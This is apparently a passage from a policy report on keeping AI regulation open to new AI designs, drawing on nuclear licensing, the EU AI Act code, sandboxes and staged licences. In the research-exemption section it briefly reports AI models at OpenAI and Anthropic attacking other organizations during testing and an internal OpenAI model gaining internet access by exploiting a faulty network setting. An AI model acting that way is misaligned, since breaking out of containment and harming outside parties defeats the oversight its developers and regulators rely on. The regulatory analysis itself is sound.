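In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission argues that AI standards should concern effects rather than how systems are built. He gives the example of a talking Elmo doll, which must meet US federal limits on radio emissions, although the rules don't specify how to build it. He opposes licensing itself, which he calls "an act of exclusion". In his experience, broadcasters gradually got rid of their public duties while their licences continued to keep competitors out.

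Part 53, the new American rules for nuclear reactors, combines a licence with standards of this kind. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), applicants assess how their own design could fail. Among other limits, they must keep the radiation dose near the plant within 25 rem in certain accidents. For most other events, they can't rely on a single safety feature or human action.

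An AI law could copy all three parts by setting a limit on harm, letting the developer explain how its own system might exceed that limit, and requiring more than one protection. Scientist AI's theorem could then count as evidence, but LawZero would also need a protection that works even if the theorem's assumptions are false.

The NRC (2026) published nine guidance documents with Part 53 and promised more. An AI regulator's guidance should include worked examples for a system that doesn't generate text.

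The EU leaves some room for other approaches. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act. An introductory clause endorses achieving equal or better safety "through alternative means" if these are also more efficient. But one of the code's exemptions favors familiar designs. A developer may skip independent outside evaluation if its new model is at least as safe as one that has already passed. To qualify, the developer must expect no materially different dangers, find no higher scores on capability tests, and know of no other difference that would raise the risk.

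OpenAI could compare a minor new model with an earlier one, but the developer of Scientist AI would have no similar model to compare it with, and so would face the extra burden of being first.

The code also lets a developer go ahead without a qualified evaluator if a serious search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds none and the developer allows for the extra uncertainty. This prevents a shortage of experts from blocking a new design. However, the least familiar systems could then get the least outside scrutiny, so it would be safer for the regulator to train evaluators or pay for them. Under the code, the EU's AI Office may help small firms with this.

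Independence matters as much as expertise. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities got top grades. The US executive branch is considering another proposal, in which an industry body would write and enforce the rules under government supervision. The body's members would understand the technology, but an entrant's competitors might decide whether the entrant's evidence was good enough. Lawfare argues that designing the body's governance carefully can address the danger of capture. That design should give entrants the right to have their applications judged by people who don't work for incumbents.

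### Research exemptions

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that aren't yet on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The exemption helps entrants by letting them build a prototype without first hiring compliance staff.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic exposed a gap in the exemption, because the models were still in testing when they attacked other organizations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. According to MLex (2026), the Commission said a company's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, and it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't give companies enough legal certainty. In early December the Commission was still assessing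 the two companies' answers, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could begin that month.

A better exemption would depend on the conditions of the experiment rather than its purpose. A developer could work without approval if it kept the system off the internet, gave access to only a few people and reported any escape. These conditions would be easy for a small laboratory to meet but harder for an incumbent that wanted its newest model to write code for the whole company.

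Isolation can fail, though. Lorica mentions that one of OpenAI's internal models got limited internet access in September by exploiting a faulty network setting. The exemption should therefore end before a system becomes capable enough to make an escape very dangerous. Requiring a short set of tests each time a developer increases the computation tenfold would help show when to end it, although a system that learns from its own experience might need tests at fixed times instead.

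### Licences in stages

A developer could also apply for permission in stages, with more evidence at each. Part 53 offers separate approvals for a site, a design, construction and operation, among others. An applicant that hasn't raised all its money can get a permit on condition that it proves its finances later. The NRC has also proposed letting some applicants reuse earlier government approvals and test results, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

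For AI, the stages might be:

1. isolated experiments, after registration
2. a trial with a few hundred users
3. sale for particular uses, such as checking computer code
4. general release

Suppose a full review costs $10 million, and only one prototype in five is good enough for general release. A law requiring the full review at the start would cost $10 million per prototype. If the early stages cost $1 million, and only the prototypes good enough for release went on to a $9 million final stage, the average cost per prototype would fall to $2.8 million. Laboratories could then afford to try more ideas, and officials would spend less time on ideas that were going to fail.

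Stages also add opportunities for delay. By the last stage, investors may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and a regulator might find it hard to refuse approval. Stages give little protection against a system that is already dangerous in an isolated experiment. They should apply to each major new generation of language models, or they would mainly delay new entrants.

### Regulatory sandboxes

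A *regulatory sandbox* lets companies develop and test a new product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. Marcelin (2026) explains in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that the AI Act requires each EU country to set up or join at least one. In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running, and 16 countries had announced no plans for one. The EU has postponed the August 2026 deadline by a year, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

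Spain's sandbox accepted 12 AI systems, and 11 had completed it when it closed in June 2026. It received 44 applications, including some from start-ups, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. Participants learned about their legal obligations, adapted their systems and then checked that they complied. The regulator used the experience to write public guides, which help companies that never took part.

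That is a good result for high-risk uses of AI, which the Spanish sandbox covered. It provides little evidence about new paradigms, because helping a company comply with existing rules is different from working out how to test a system the rules didn't anticipate. An EU-level sandbox might be more relevant to general AI. The AI Office may now create one, with priority for smaller companies (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

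The best evidence of what sandboxes achieve comes from British financial companies. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that companies raised 15 percent more money after entering Britain's sandbox and were 50 percent more likely to raise any. They also survived longer and registered more patents. An earlier version (2020) found that the effect was strongest for small and young firms. It was weaker where the chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that the regulator's guidance was part of the benefit.

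Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, are less convinced that participants benefited. Companies in the sandbox did better than similar companies outside it, but no better than they had before entering, so the regulator may simply have chosen good companies. However, after a company entered the sandbox, more start-ups joined its industry and raised more money.

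The paper suggests that the other start-ups could copy what the regulator had already accepted. The first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the regulator that investors could certify themselves through short tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms knew they could probably do the same. An AI regulator could publish the tests it had accepted for the first Scientist AI system, so the next developer wouldn't have to start from scratch.

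None of these results show that sandboxes make products safer. Marcelin also warns that some countries may have fewer resources for supervision, and that developers may choose the least strict sandbox. An unsafe AI could affect people in every member state, so a country shouldn't be able to attract developers by supervising them less.

### Public computing for alternatives

Even under lighter rules, developers of alternative kinds of AI would need money for computing. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours if each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs $1.4 million, so a government could fund ten such runs for $14 million. Several alternatives could then go beyond the prototype stage, though none could compete with the largest language models.

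Public computing would also help with oversight. The government could require safety tests in exchange for computing time and watch for unexpected behavior during training. But officials might favor applicants with a record in language models, as the EU's contest did, and ordinary AI chips would be of little use for a design that needs different hardware. Cheap computing could also help someone build a more dangerous system, so developers should have to pass the tests before moving from a small training run to a larger one.

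### Expiry dates

American reactor regulation shows the risk of rules with no expiry date. The government issued the first reactor licensing rules, Part 50, in 1956 and added another set in 1989, but applicants had no framework that suited every kind of reactor until 2026. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law and gives them a chance to remove tests that suit only an old design.

An expiry date also lets opponents end the protection just by blocking the renewal vote. A company with a dangerous model might lobby to delay renewal, then release the model when the law lapsed. Investors in slow projects would also find it harder to plan, because they couldn't know which rules would apply when the product was ready.

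A safer approach would be to keep the basic duties permanent and let only the technical tests expire. Suppose a law required developers to keep catastrophic risk below a set limit, and a separate list of accepted tests expired after two years unless the regulator renewed it. If the regulator missed the date, the limit would still apply, and developers could propose their own evidence. The experts who chaired the work on the EU's code recommend a similar schedule, with reviews about every two years and emergency updates only in very rare cases.

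### A checklist for reading a bill

| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a developer under the law? | Spending or tested abilities, with a power to designate exceptions | A definition that assumes large text models |
| What must the developer prove? | That the system keeps harm below a stated limit | That it passes a fixed set of chatbot tests |
| May it run small experiments first? | Yes, in isolation and with few users | It needs a full licence for each training run, or there is no limit on testing |
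| When do the main costs begin? | As the system gets more capable or more users | Before anyone knows whether the idea works |
| Who judges the evidence? | Independent people who know several kinds of AI | Evaluators who depend on incumbents for work |
| What happens if no evaluator understands the design? | The regulator pays for one or helps to develop a test | The application waits indefinitely, or nobody examines the system |
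| Can the first approval help later applicants? | The regulator publishes the method but protects trade secrets | Every developer has to negotiate alone |
| When will officials revise the tests? | On a fixed date, while basic duties continue | Never, or the whole law ends on that date |

A bill doesn't need a good answer to every question. If a law applies only to companies spending $1 billion a year, its tests can be rather clumsy without harming many entrants, but the same tests would do much more harm in a law that applies to everyone.

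### Signs that a law is shutting approaches out

After a law passes, the regulator should publish figures for each kind of AI, not only for each company. Several patterns would suggest that the rules are a problem:

- **Longer waits for unfamiliar designs.** Some extra time is reasonable for the first system of a new kind. If the third still takes much longer than a new language model, officials probably haven't learned how to assess it.
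- **Repeated requests for the same exemption.** If every developer of a world model asks to skip the same test, the test is probably wrong for world models.
- **Laboratories that stop just below a threshold.** One may have stopped for technical reasons. Five that stop just before the duties begin are probably avoiding the duties.
- **Evaluators with only one kind of experience.** If none of them has assessed anything except language models after two years, a new kind of developer has nobody to hire.
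- **Withdrawn applications.** These matter more than refusals, because a developer that runs out of money while it waits never gets a refusal.

The regulator should also ask teams that give up why they stopped and whether they had finished their experiments. A team whose system failed its own tests would probably have stopped even without the law. A team with good results that couldn't find an evaluator, or couldn't afford to wait for one, is much better evidence of lock-out.
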